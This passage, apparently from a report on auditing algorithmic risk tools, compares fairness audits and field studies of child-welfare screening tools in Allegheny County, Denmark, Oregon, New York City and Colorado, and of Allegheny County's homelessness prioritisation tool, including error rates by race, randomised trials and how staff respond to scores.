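Disability enters the model in a similar way. The 2021 version had three predictors from the county's behavioural-health data (mental-health and addiction services). One recorded whether the child had any history there, another whether the alleged perpetrator did, and the third counted the days since a parent's last contact. When the auditors compared people in the data who matched on every predictor except the alleged perpetrator's history, those with the history scored between 0 and 3 points higher. Three points would move a score from 15, where the screener decides, to 18, where the default is usually to investigate.

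The county has no such records for parents who pay for private treatment. The tool therefore detects disability mainly among people who rely on public services, and two parents with the same diagnosis can get different scores because one has better insurance. The matched comparison shows that the mark raises scores, but determining whether the tool overestimates risk for parents with disabilities would require error rates or calibration by disability status. An agency would need to plan for that analysis, because treatment records don't reliably identify who has a disability.

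The auditors then retrained the model without these predictors. Leaving out juvenile probation lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737, and leaving out the "ever" predictors had the same effect. With either change, the model wrongly ordered about two more pairs of children in every 1,000. Removing the behavioural-health data, or all three sets together, lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

That makes these predictors hard to defend on grounds of accuracy, but dropping them narrows the racial gap only slightly. Among referrals that listed five or more people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others. Without the "ever" predictors, the gap fell from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6. AUC averages over the whole ranking, so a small change in it could hide a larger one among the highest scores. Before dropping the predictors, the county should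 compare how many removals the tool misses with and without them at its actual cut-off.

An agency could do something similar with an LLM classifier by deleting mentions of old jail stays or psychiatric care from past case notes and checking how much accuracy the classifier loses. The agency would have to make sure that other passages didn't reveal the same facts.

Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues, who wrote the ACLU's public summary of the audit, say they asked the county and the tool's designers for comments and received none. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services defends the tool more generally by citing an ethics review it commissioned, which found the AFST appropriate largely because it was more accurate than the alternatives. The ACLU's results weaken that argument. Removing the disputed predictors reduced accuracy only slightly, so a version without them would beat the same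 alternatives by almost as much.

Ho and Burke (2022) reported in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* that when other researchers found racial gaps in the tool's recommendations, the county called their work "hypothetical" and noted that staff can override a score. The same reply would apply to the ACLU's figures of 33 and 20 percent, which describe what the tool would have recommended for families reported before it existed.

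Neither side is neutral. The county runs the tool, and its contractors validated it. The ACLU campaigns for limits on such systems and ends its audit by questioning whether agencies should use them at all. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* lists race among the inputs, although the model has no race variable, so the audit itself is a better guide than HRDAG's publicity about it. HRDAG also says the ACLU got involved after the US Justice Department became concerned about parents with disabilities.

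### Denmark: a formula without data

Danish researchers, inspired by the AFST, developed a tool called Decision Support, which gave caseworkers a score from 1 to 10 for each reported child. Two municipalities tried it on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019. For *Failing Our Youngest*, Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) obtained the tool's formula, but not its training data, through a freedom of information request. The developers declined to share the code or the performance results.

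The formula was enough to reveal how the tool treated age. It has nine inputs: the child's age, plus counts and types of past reports, services and removals. For a child with zeros on everything except age, it reduces to about

$$r=-0.035+0.0112\times\text{age in years}$$

The tool then converts $r$ into a score using fixed cut-offs. A newborn gets 1, and a 17-year-old who is otherwise identical gets 8. Each earlier report in the past 90 days adds about 0.044 to $r$, roughly as much as four years of age.

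Hansen and colleagues used the formula to score invented children, changing one detail at a time. By their calculation, a 17-year-old with no reports scored 8, the same as a one-year-old with a report of physical or sexual abuse. A newborn whose parents had a substance-abuse problem scored 6.

The true results were probably worse, because the auditors counted the new report as one of the child's earlier reports. In the training data, however, the average number of reports in the past 90 days was 0.49, and it would be at least 1 if the new report were included. Without that extra report, the one-year-old scores 6 and the newborn scores 4, while a 17-year-old with a first report of a less serious kind still scores 8. A case from the pilot supports this reading. A two-year-old with suspected neglect, whom the social worker had given a 9, got a 1 from the tool, and the formula can't produce a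 1 if the new report is counted.

The auditors call this age discrimination. They show that the tool treats age as a risk, but without outcome data they can't show that its predictions were less accurate for younger children. The label it predicted counted a child as maltreated if, within six months, authorities removed the child, started a preventive service or received a severe report. A severe report could mean that the child had committed a crime, so that part of the label didn't fit toddlers. The tool may have predicted this label quite well at every age and still have been useless for finding babies in danger.

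The developers paused further pilots after legal experts questioned whether the tool could be tested on real cases. According to *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, Danish agencies and researchers tried four times to develop such models, and none reached full use.

### Oregon: a fairness correction that raised false positives

Oregon built a correction for bias into its Safety at Screening Tool from the start. The state's Department of Human Services (DHS) described the method in November 2019. The tool used more than 180 variables, including race, all from child-welfare records. It predicted whether each child would be removed from home within two years if the state investigated, and whether there would be a future investigation if it did not. Screeners saw scores from 1 to 4.

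The department defined fairness as equal error rates. It computed the false negative rate and the false positive rate for four racial and ethnic groups, then divided the lower rate by the higher one for every pair of groups. The worst of these ratios was the tool's fairness score:

$$B=\min_{g,h}\left\{\frac{\text{FNR}_g}{\text{FNR}_h},\;\frac{\text{FPR}_g}{\text{FPR}_h}\right\}$$

$B$ is 1 when all groups have equal rates. To raise $B$, the department gave each group its own cut-offs, so two children with the same predicted risk could receive a 2 and a 3, depending on their race. For removal, $B$ rose from 0.43 to 0.76. The table gives the rates before and after the change. The report labels the groups with codes, which appear to have these meanings.

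| Group | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 36% → 29% | 15% → 21% |
| Hispanic | 29% → 27% | 19% → 21% |
| Native American | 24% → 30% | 34% → 27% |
| White or Asian | 34% → 30% | 16% → 20% |
| All children | 33% → 29% | 17% → 21% |

Among children who were never removed, Native American children were about twice as likely as Black or White children to get a high score before the correction. The correction narrowed that gap, but the tool then missed more of the Native American children whom courts removed.

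For Black children it did the reverse. The original model had missed more of the Black children whom courts later removed, so equalizing error rates meant lowering the threshold for flagging them, which raised their false positive rate by six points. A parent worried about needless investigations would hardly call that a fairness correction, though someone worried about missed abuse might. The measure $B$ treats both errors alike and doesn't reflect the rise in the false positive rate for children overall.

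The department reported that accuracy fell only from 81 to 79 percent. Accuracy is a poor measure here because courts removed only 7 percent of the children, so a tool that rated every child low risk would have been 93 percent accurate.

In its launch plans, the *Safety at Screening Research Brief*, Oregon DHS expected racial disproportionality in removals to fall by December 2019. It also warned that the tool's effect would be hard to separate from other changes, because the state was merging its hotlines and hiring mostly new staff at the same time. In May 2022 the department told employees that it would stop using the tool at the end of June, to reduce disparities in investigations. A spokesman declined to tell Ho and Burke what disparities had influenced the decision. Outsiders therefore have detailed error rates from before the launch but no explanation of what, if anything, went wrong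 afterwards.

### New York: an internal audit

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) uses its tool later in the process, scoring every investigation on its tenth day. A quality-assurance team uses the ranking to choose which investigations to review, and can review about 3,000 of the 50,000 each year, or 6 percent. The label is a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools CY 2023* (2024). As in Allegheny County, the highest-scoring child determines the score for the case.

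A review can lead to more interviews, including with relatives, or to consultations with ACS's lawyers. ACS does not tell families or caseworkers about the score. It says that staff make all decisions about services, and that it has not studied how the extra review affects removals.

The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) drew on an internal technical audit that the outlet obtained through a records request. The model has 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number of siblings, and the caretaker's physical and mental health. It has no race variable, but according to the audit, geography may act as a partial proxy for race, and predictions are "more likely to be incorrect than correct" because severe harm is rare.

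ACS defends the model by saying that the old way of choosing cases was worse. Its audit found that the model predicted harm better than earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one year old. According to Vice, ACS also told the state comptroller that the model produced fewer false positives than experienced caseworkers and was more equitable by race. That may well be true, but The Markup's article contains no error rates by race or disability, so a reader can't check it.

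Accounts of the tool differ even on basic facts. The city's summary says that ACS trained it on investigations from April 2014 to April 2016, while The Markup gives 2013 and 2014. The summary describes the inputs as records of child-welfare involvement, which barely suggests that a parent's health affects the score. New York City (2025) still listed the tool in its report for 2024.

### What each auditor had to work with

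| Tool | What the auditors had | What they could measure |
|---|---|---|
| AFST, tested by its developers | Full records, outcomes and the model | Calibration and error rates by race |
| AFST, tested by the ACLU and HRDAG | De-identified records, outcomes, model weights and some live data | Effects of household scoring and of dropping predictors |
| Decision Support, Denmark | The formula and cut-offs | Scores for invented children |
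| Safety at Screening, Oregon | The agency's own records and model | Error rates by race before and after a correction |
| New York's tool | An internal audit, through a journalist | Inputs and the agency's stated concerns |

The Danish approach needs the least cooperation and would also work on an LLM classifier. An auditor without access to the model's weights could write case notes about invented children, change only the age, and compare the answers. This would take many more runs than testing a nine-input formula, because the effect of age could depend on the rest of the text.

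The ACLU needed data on real families for its household result, because invented families can't show how often Black households have several children or an old jail record. Measuring error rates also required those families' outcomes. An agency that buys an LLM classifier from a vendor may never see the model's weights, but it has past cases and their outcomes. It could give both to an outside auditor, with permission to run the classifier on the cases.

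## What changed in child-welfare decisions once staff saw the scores

Tests on old referrals measure how a model ranks families. At a working hotline, a person sees the score and then decides, so those tests can't show which families the agency will investigate. Several teams have studied the decisions themselves, mostly in Allegheny County and Colorado. One study found that the racial gap in investigations narrowed after Allegheny County introduced the AFST. Another found that the gap would have been wider if staff had always followed the AFST's scores. These findings are compatible because the first compares investigations before and after the tool was introduced, while the second compares staff's actual decisions with what would have happened if they had followed the scores.

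### Who can overrule the score

Allegheny County's rules make it harder to screen out a high-scoring family than to investigate a low-scoring one. When the default is to investigate, the screener sees the words "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and only a supervisor can approve screening the family out. The county added a default for low scores in November 2018, but staff can investigate these families without a supervisor's approval, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. For all other referrals, the screener sees the number and there is no default.

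Supervisors still have the final say, as they did before the tool existed. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), staff investigated only 61 percent of the referrals that scored in the "mandatory" range between December 2016 and November 2018, along with 47 percent of those rated high, 42 percent of those rated medium and 31 percent of those rated low. An auditor who assumed that staff follow the default and investigate every "mandatory" referral would have been wrong about four in ten of them.

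### Before and after the launch in Allegheny County

Rittenhouse and colleagues obtained the county's referrals from 2010 to 2020. They used the 79,725 neglect referrals and 13,925 abuse referrals made before October 2019, so that they could follow each family for about six months before the pandemic. They counted a referral as Black if any child on it was Black, and as White if it listed a White child and no Black child. They also scored referrals from 2013 onwards with a single later version of the model, which let them compare families with the same score before and after the tool's launch in August 2016.

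The main estimate is a difference between two gaps. With $B$ and $W$ as the shares of Black and White neglect referrals that staff investigated,

$$\text{change in gap}=(B_{\text{after}}-W_{\text{after}})-(B_{\text{before}}-W_{\text{before}})$$

Before the launch, staff investigated Black referrals 10.9 percentage points more often than White ones. After it, the gap fell by 3.3 points, or 31 percent. Part of the original gap reflects differences between the referrals, so the team also compared referrals with the same score and similar allegations, callers and children. Among those, the gap was 6.4 points before the launch and fell by 3.1 points.

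The largest change came at scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6.0 points from 9.2. The high-risk default covers most of these referrals, which suggests that the rule about who must approve a screen-out mattered more than the score. At those scores, staff investigated White families more often than they had before the launch. An agency can narrow a gap by investigating more of one group or fewer of the other, so an audit should report both groups' rates as well as the gap.

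The score could affect removals only indirectly, because investigators never see it. To estimate that effect, the team used abuse referrals as a control group, since staff investigated practically all of them in both periods. With $G$ as the Black–White gap in the share of referrals that led to a child's removal within three months, the estimate is

$$(G^{\text{neglect}}_{\text{after}}-G^{\text{neglect}}_{\text{before}})-(G^{\text{abuse}}_{\text{after}}-G^{\text{abuse}}_{\text{before}})$$

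Comparing the two kinds of referral cancels out changes that affect both equally, such as judges becoming more reluctant to remove Black children. The removal gap for neglect referrals had been about 3.5 points, and it fell by 1.7. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 3.5 points to roughly zero. A simpler comparison, without the control group but with data back to 2010, gave a more precise estimate, a fall of 1.9 points.

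The team also checked whether screening decisions had improved, by counting decisions that looked wrong in hindsight.

| Share of neglect referrals | White, before → after | Black, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Screened out, but a child was removed within six months | 1.5% → 1.2% | 3.0% → 2.7% |
| Investigated, with no removal within six months | 37.0% → 35.6% | 42.8% → 41.2% |
| Investigated, with no allegation confirmed | 21.7% → 17.8% | 24.8% → 20.2% |

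All six figures fell, although the evidence is weakest for the drop in missed removals among Black referrals. Rittenhouse and colleagues call these figures false negative and false positive rates, but they appear to be shares of all referrals. Staff investigate every abuse referral, so the usual false positive rate for those would be 100 percent, but the published figures before the launch are 94 percent for White referrals and 89 percent for Black ones. Such shares can fall simply because fewer children have the outcome, so the drops don't establish that staff became less likely to miss a child in danger. The racial gap in missed removals was 1.5 points both before and after the launch.

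The estimated unwarranted disparity, meaning the gap between Black and White children with the same potential for future maltreatment, fell from between 8.8 and 10.4 points to between 6.2 and 7.2 points.

### What else changed at the same time

All the before-and-after estimates for investigations assume that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the timing of the launch was unrelated to other changes in the county's process. Yet the county's 2019 summary lists several changes that came in with the tool. Staff previously had to visit any household with a child under 7 before deciding whether to investigate. The new rule covered children under 4, plus a few special cases. Screeners, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors, also began to make recommendations.

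The visiting rule could have affected the racial gap, because Black referrals tend to involve more young children. The regression adjusts for children's ages, but it assumes that age affects screening the same way in both periods. Still, the default at the highest scores is a better explanation than a different visiting rule for why the gap shrank most at those scores.

The trend before the launch also makes it hard to isolate the tool's effect on the racial gap. The county paid Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to evaluate the tool twice. Their 2019 evaluation compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. They found that investigation rates had already been falling before the launch, and faster for Black children than for White children. After the launch the declines largely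 stopped, most noticeably for Black children. If the gap was already closing, it would have been smaller in later years even without the tool.

Rittenhouse and colleagues, whose data start in 2010, find no consistent trend in the gap before the launch. Their longer series deserves more weight on that point. Their yearly estimates also show the overall gap dropping sharply when the tool arrived and then widening again, with a lasting reduction only among high-scoring referrals. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared decisions before and after the launch and found no change in racial or socioeconomic disparities.

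The Stanford team's second evaluation covered a later period. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, a summary from September 2023, reports that the gap shrank by 32 percent for investigations, 92 percent for opened cases and 100 percent for removals. Only the result for opened cases is marked as statistically significant. The "after" period, October 2019 to March 2021, fell mostly within the pandemic, and the evaluators had to adjust for that.

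The summary compares these results with two other studies and calls the alignment "striking". Two of the three studies use the same county's records, and the summary relies on drafts of the two other studies that have since changed. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated in their draft that the removal gap closed by 73 percent, but the figure in their published paper is 48 percent. In the third study, a trial in Colorado, the result for racial and other gaps in children's hospital visits is no longer statistically significant, because the researchers found an error in how their statistics software had run the test.

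The studies also disagree about consistency between screeners. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 referrals in each period, and found that the racial gap varied less between screeners after the launch. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no clear gain in consistency among 11 busier screeners. For a screener with 10 Black and 10 White referrals, the gap has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so much of the variation between screeners with few referrals would be chance.

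Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, helped build the AFST. They still work with the county and disclose interests in a consulting company that does this kind of analysis. The paper's main result is plausible, particularly for high-scoring referrals, but people with no stake in the tool need to confirm it. A randomised trial would also separate the tool's effect from that of other changes made at its launch.

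### Randomised trials

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports such a trial, which ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. A computer assigned 4,681 children, household by household, to one of two groups. The team deciding whether to investigate could look up a score from 1 to 20 for families in the first group but not the second. Vaithianathan and colleagues also developed this tool, which predicted removal within two years, mostly from past contact with child-welfare services. It did not use race, ethnicity, disability or the current allegation.

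Using the tool was voluntary, and no score triggered a default decision. Each team had about five members, who discussed the referral until they agreed. Their notes contained the score in 73 percent of the cases where they could have looked it up.

Access to the score did not change the total number of investigations. Children in the first group later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions with an injury, though this result was just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). These outcomes are a strength of the trial because they come from hospitals and don't depend on a later decision by the child-welfare agency.

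The racial results are striking, but the trial included only 170 Black children. Without the score, staff investigated Black children 20 percentage points more often than other children, and the difference was 60 points among children with below-median scores. With the score, staff investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. When Grimon and Mills split the Black children by group and by high or low score, the smallest cell had 23 children. A percentage based on 23 children has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and the true margin is wider because siblings share a decision. Across all Black children, the score lowered the investigation rate by 13 points, but this estimate is also imprecise.

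An agency planning a trial of its own can work out roughly how many referrals it would need. Let $r$ be the share of referrals it investigates, $b$ the share that are Black and $\delta$ the change in the racial gap that it wants to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that change at the usual 5 percent significance level, with half the referrals in each arm, it needs about

$$N\approx\frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,r(1-r)}{\delta^2\,b(1-b)}$$

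In Allegheny County, staff investigated 44 percent of neglect referrals, and half of all neglect referrals involved Black children. Under those conditions, the formula gives a sample of about 28,000 referrals to detect a change of 3.3 points, the size of the change there. The county handled around 1,000 neglect referrals a month after the launch, so the trial would take more than two years. If only 4 percent of referrals involved Black children, as in the Colorado trial, it would need about 185,000 referrals. Most counties therefore couldn't use a short pilot of an LLM classifier to rule out a racial effect as large as the one in Allegheny County. They would have to pool their data or accept that a pilot can detect only very large effects.

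A second randomised trial has similar limits. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. Later reports of maltreatment fell. They found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities, but by the same formula a trial of that size could easily miss a change of a few points. The increase in foster care also means that a score can affect placement decisions when the people who see it help make them.

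Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, studied tools that staff use during investigations, with data from 121 counties in eight states. After counties adopted a tool, investigators confirmed maltreatment for about 1 percent fewer of the children they investigated. The decline was mainly among low-risk, Black and Hispanic children, while the rate for White children did not change significantly. Counties chose whether to adopt a tool, so this is weaker evidence than a trial, but it covers far more places.

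### The score alone, staff alone and the two together

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions of Allegheny County's staff with what would have happened if the AFST had made every decision. (This Cheng is not the lead author of the Allegheny housing study.) Staff decisions produced a smaller gap between Black and White children than the score alone would have. GroupLens' plain-language account, published under the same title in 2022, takes its numbers from a later, extended analysis rather than the original paper. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found the same direction.

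The team's interviews suggest that staff may have narrowed the gap, intentionally or not, by ignoring some of the old records that the AFST gives weight to. One worker checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the family's present situation. The ACLU's audit found that old records of this kind are more common in Black households.

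Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff who had the score with staff who didn't, and Cheng and colleagues compared staff who had the score with the score alone. Staff with the score can do better in both comparisons, as in this invented example with 100 families in each group.

| Who decides | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 50 | 40 | 10 |
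| Score alone | 55 | 35 | 20 |
| Staff with the score | 46 | 40 | 6 |

Here, following the score alone would produce a gap twice as wide as the one staff produce on their own. But when staff see the scores, they drop eight low-scoring Black families they would otherwise have investigated and add four others. Among White families, they drop four and add four. Staff also screen out many high-scoring Black families because the records are old and the new complaint is minor. Because the score and the staff make different mistakes, using them together corrects some of both.

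Grimon and Mills could estimate all three gaps for the Colorado county. To estimate the gap for the score alone, they ranked the children whose scores staff had not seen and assumed the agency would investigate the top 30 percent, about its actual rate. The gap was smallest when staff had the score, whether they compared children by race, ethnicity, sex or family income, although some of the differences are imprecisely estimated. Using the score alone would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than staff made without it.

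Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison with the score alone is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the AFST to run without people. That is a fair defence of the county, but it is less useful to an agency that plans to let an LLM classifier close low-priority referrals without staff review. That agency needs disparity figures for the classifier's own output. An agency whose staff will review every output also needs figures for the decisions staff make with and without the classifier.

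### When staff follow a score

For a time, a software fault caused the AFST to show some screeners wrongly computed scores, which let De-Arteaga and colleagues test whether screeners followed them. Decisions had moved closer to the scores in general after the tool's launch, but screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) also uses the fault, and finds that screeners were more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low. Screeners could still read the family's records and hear the allegation, so they had other grounds for concern. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that the fault affected few referrals and that the displayed score was usually close to the correct one, which makes this a mild test.

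Senior screeners in Allegheny County recommended investigation more often than junior and temporary staff did for similar referrals with the same score. An agency that tests a classifier with a few experienced volunteers may therefore see a different investigation rate once all staff use it.

The most direct evidence on how staff talk about scores comes from Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a similar tool. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings, filmed by the county for the study, in which caseworkers decided which reports to investigate. The meetings covered 207 referrals. Scores were available for some of them, and caseworkers looked up the score after discussing the family and reaching a view.

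Caseworkers accepted scores that matched their own judgment and mostly ignored those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen showed what percentage of children with each score were later removed from their homes, but caseworkers discussed only the number from 1 to 20. When a high or low score didn't match their judgment, they usually discounted it, saying that it gave too much weight to old history or didn't account for the new report. Some of these explanations were wrong. For instance, caseworkers assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, but this tool didn't use them.

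Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, caseworkers had planned to screen out the referral and reconsidered after seeing a 16 or a 20. There was no significant association between score and decision across the referrals. The recordings date from soon after the county introduced the tool, and caseworkers knew researchers would study them, so habits may have changed since. But the Colorado trial had a similar result. Staff there did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the scores. Their notes mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time more often, and Grimon and Mills think the score may have freed them to concentrate on the new allegation in light of the family's history. They can't rule out that any number on the screen would have worked as a reminder.

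In both Colorado counties, the tool had no access to the current allegation, so staff had information it lacked and a good reason to disagree with its score. Grimon and Mills suggest that this separation may have helped staff and the tool complement each other. An LLM classifier that reads the call notes would remove that separation. An error in the notes could then mislead both the classifier and the person checking it, and staff could no longer assume that the classifier lacked the new report. An agency could measure how staff respond by having them record a decision before and after they see the classifier's output, then comparing the changes by group.

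## A housing tool audited before launch and studied afterwards

Allegheny County commissioned a fairness audit of the AHA before using it, and the audit rated the risk of racial discrimination as low. Researchers later studied who enrolled in housing programmes after the launch. Black and White people got similar scores, but White people were still more likely to enrol. The auditors had tested only the scores, and most of the remaining gap arose elsewhere in the process.

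### The audit and its verdict

The auditors worked for the consultancy Eticas and finished their analysis in March 2020, five months before the launch. Castillo, Martín Zamorano and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness*, examined 5,550 assessments from January 2016 to March 2017. After dropping records missing race, gender or age, they had 3,829 assessments of single people and 1,194 of people in families with children.

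They compared the tool's combined score with the three outcomes it then predicted, separately by race, gender, age, disability and veteran status. A score of 9 or 10 counted as high risk for single people, while the cut-off for families was 8, or 7 for emergency-room visits. The table shows the false negative rates by race and gender.

| Outcome | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
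| Single people: psychiatric stay | 43% | 49% | 54% | 41% |
| Single people: emergency room | 46% | 51% | 57% | 41% |
| Single people: jail | 62% | 59% | 62% | 61% |
| Families: psychiatric stay | 52% | 57% | 57% | 33% |
| Families: emergency room | 64% | 55% | 62% | 54% |
| Families: jail | 68% | 51% | 61% | 70% |

The auditors rated the risk of racial discrimination "LOW" because they found no large differences that suggested it. They rated the risk for gender "MEDIUM" because the tool seemed to under-protect women slightly.

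### Testing the audit's two rules

The auditors based these verdicts on two rules of thumb. Under the ten-point rule, they compared the share of each group that the tool rated high-risk with the share that had the outcome, and treated a difference of less than 10 percentage points as less of a concern. For example, the tool rated 23.0 percent of single Black people high-risk, and 20.4 percent had a psychiatric stay. The figures for single White people were 22.9 and 22.6 percent.

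A tool can pass the ten-point rule without flagging the right people. This tool rated about 22 percent of all single people high-risk. Flagging 22 percent of them at random would have passed the rule for every racial group and both genders, because each group's outcome rate was within 9 points of 22 percent.

Under the doubling rule, a gap in false negative rates counted as strong only if one group's rate was at least twice another's. It was a matter of concern only if the group with the higher rate was already disadvantaged. This rule ignores how many people each rate is based on. The usual check is to divide the gap by its standard error. With $f$ as a group's false negative rate and $n$ as the number of its members who had the outcome,

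$$z=\frac{f_a-f_b}{\sqrt{\dfrac{f_a(1-f_a)}{n_a}+\dfrac{f_b(1-f_b)}{n_b}}}$$

Chance alone rarely produces a $z$ above 2. Among single people, 315 women and 495 men had a psychiatric stay, and the gap of 54 to 41 percent gives a $z$ of about 3.6. For emergency-room visits it is about 4.9. Both gaps pass the doubling rule easily. The racial gap for psychiatric stays, which favours Black people, has a $z$ of only about 1.7, so it could well be chance. (These values are slightly too high, because some people appear in the data more than once.)

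The gender gap is also large in practice. If the tool had missed single women at the same rate as single men, it would have flagged about 41 more of the 315 women with a psychiatric stay and about 72 more of the 447 with frequent emergency-room visits.

The doubling rule has another flaw when false negative rates are high, as they usually are when housing is scarce. In families, the tool missed 51 percent of the White people who later went to jail, so the rate for Black people could not have been double that even if the tool had missed all of them. Elsewhere in the audit, the authors call an increase of more than 50 percent problematic. Women's rates for the two health outcomes were 32 and 39 percent above men's, so they pass this stricter test too.

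The audit's text is also inconsistent with its tables. Women's disadvantage is described in the text as less than 10 percentage points, but the tables show gaps of 13 and 16. The false negative rate for jail among single White people is 59 percent in the table and 52 percent in the discussion. The Black rate is 62 percent, so the gap could be due to chance if the table is right, but it would be 2.7 standard errors to the disadvantage of Black people if the discussion is right. A county official reading the "LOW" verdict on race would need to know which figure is correct.

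### Black families and combinations of traits

The low-risk verdict on race covers single people and families together, although their results differ. In families, the tool missed a larger share of Black people than of White people for both jail and emergency-room visits. Only 72 Black and 35 White people in families had a jail booking, so the 17-point gap for jail is about 1.7 standard errors. This is too weak to establish discrimination, but it is also poor support for a low-risk verdict, and it would have been more accurate to conclude that there were too few cases to tell.

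The auditors wrote that a proper audit should look at combinations of traits, and listed three to examine: gender with health, race with disability, and age with health. In the results table, each is marked "Report to follow". When the developers reprinted the table in the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020), they left out those three rows. Data on the largest combined groups was not scarce, since Black women accounted for 1,497 of the 5,531 assessments in the developers' version of the dataset.

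The developers went further than the auditors in one respect, by simulating who would get housing. Using assessments from November 2018 to December 2019, they filled a year's expected vacancies twice, ranking people once by the VI-SPDAT and once by the AHA, with the same eligibility rules each time. Of 415 places for single people, Black people got 127 with the VI-SPDAT and 203 with the AHA. Single women got 14 fewer places with the AHA. Of 192 places for families, Black families got 99 with the VI-SPDAT and 85 with the AHA.

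Before anyone had studied the tool in use, the county had a forecast of a large gain for single Black people. It also had the false negative rates and the simulation, which both suggested possible problems for Black families.

### Enrolment after the launch

Cheng and colleagues studied 6,542 assessments of single adults, all Black or White, from January 2018 to March 2022. About a third took place after the launch. The researchers ran the AHA on the records from before the launch to compare people by the same score in both periods.

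| | Black, before | White, before | Black, after | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score | 7.5 | 8.4 | – | – |
| Average AHA score | 6.5 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Service rate | 14.5% | 17.6% | 19.5% | 23.3% |

The scores were consistent with what the audit had suggested. White people had scored higher than Black people on the survey, as in other places, but the two groups scored about the same on the AHA, with Black people slightly higher. The scores also influenced who got help. Before the launch, people with higher AHA scores were no more likely to enrol once the researchers adjusted for eligibility. Afterwards, each extra point was associated with about 35 percent higher odds of enrolling.

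Yet the racial gap in service rates was 3.1 percentage points before the launch and 3.8 after it. Among the Black and White people who enrolled, the Black share rose only from about 46 to 47 percent. The simulation had forecast that the Black share of all places for single people would rise from 31 to 49 percent. The two sets of shares aren't strictly comparable, because the simulation included people of other or unknown race. But the simulation clearly overstated how badly Black people had done under the old system, perhaps because it ranked people by their survey scores under the new rules, which isn't how staff had filled places. It also assumed that everyone would get an AHA score.

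The study can't rule out a modest improvement. The 95 percent interval implied by the service rates runs from a fall in the gap of about 3.4 points to a rise of about 4.8. A fall of 3 points would have almost closed the pre-launch gap. The researchers also tested whether the gap had narrowed among people with AHA scores of 9 or 10. That estimate favours Black people but is too imprecise to show whether the gap narrowed.

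The pandemic makes it even harder to isolate the tool's effect. Pennsylvania's stay-at-home order began in March 2020 and ended in the county that September, a month after the launch. During the order, the county changed its programmes to reduce the number of people without housing, and service rates rose for both groups, so the overall rise can't be attributed to the tool. The racial gap narrowed briefly after the launch and had widened again by the following spring, but these quarterly changes were not statistically significant.

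The study left out families and young people's households, which made up 36 percent of assessments, because the rules for ranking them are more complicated. It therefore can't show whether Black families lost places, as the simulation had forecast. The county's later figures don't settle this either. Black people made up 65 percent of the family assessments in the audit and 56 percent of high-scoring families in the county's tests of the updated tool, but these figures come from different years and don't measure errors.

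### The fallback survey

The fallback for people with thin records is a survey built from VI-SPDAT questions. The developers dropped 39 questions that staff disliked asking or found repetitive, then used a statistical model to weight the rest. Staff must use the survey if the person has had an ID in the county's database for less than 90 days, moved to the county in the past 90 days, hasn't lived there consistently, or is fleeing domestic violence. The AHA still produces a score, and the higher of the two counts.

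The developers expected staff to need the fallback in fewer than 10 percent of cases. In Cheng and colleagues' data, staff used it in 18 percent of the assessments after the launch (399 of 2,219). They used it for 24.5 percent of White people and 11.8 percent of Black people.

An auditor could have predicted that difference from data on single adults assessed before the launch. About 13 percent of White people and 4 percent of Black people in that group had records that were too new under the 90-day test. But the Eticas audit did not cover the fallback, and the developers' report does not break down the fallback's accuracy by race.

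Among people who took the survey, 30.0 percent of White people and 15.4 percent of Black people enrolled in a programme. These figures make it possible to work out the service rate for everyone else. For White people it is

$$\frac{0.233-0.245\times0.300}{1-0.245}\approx0.21$$

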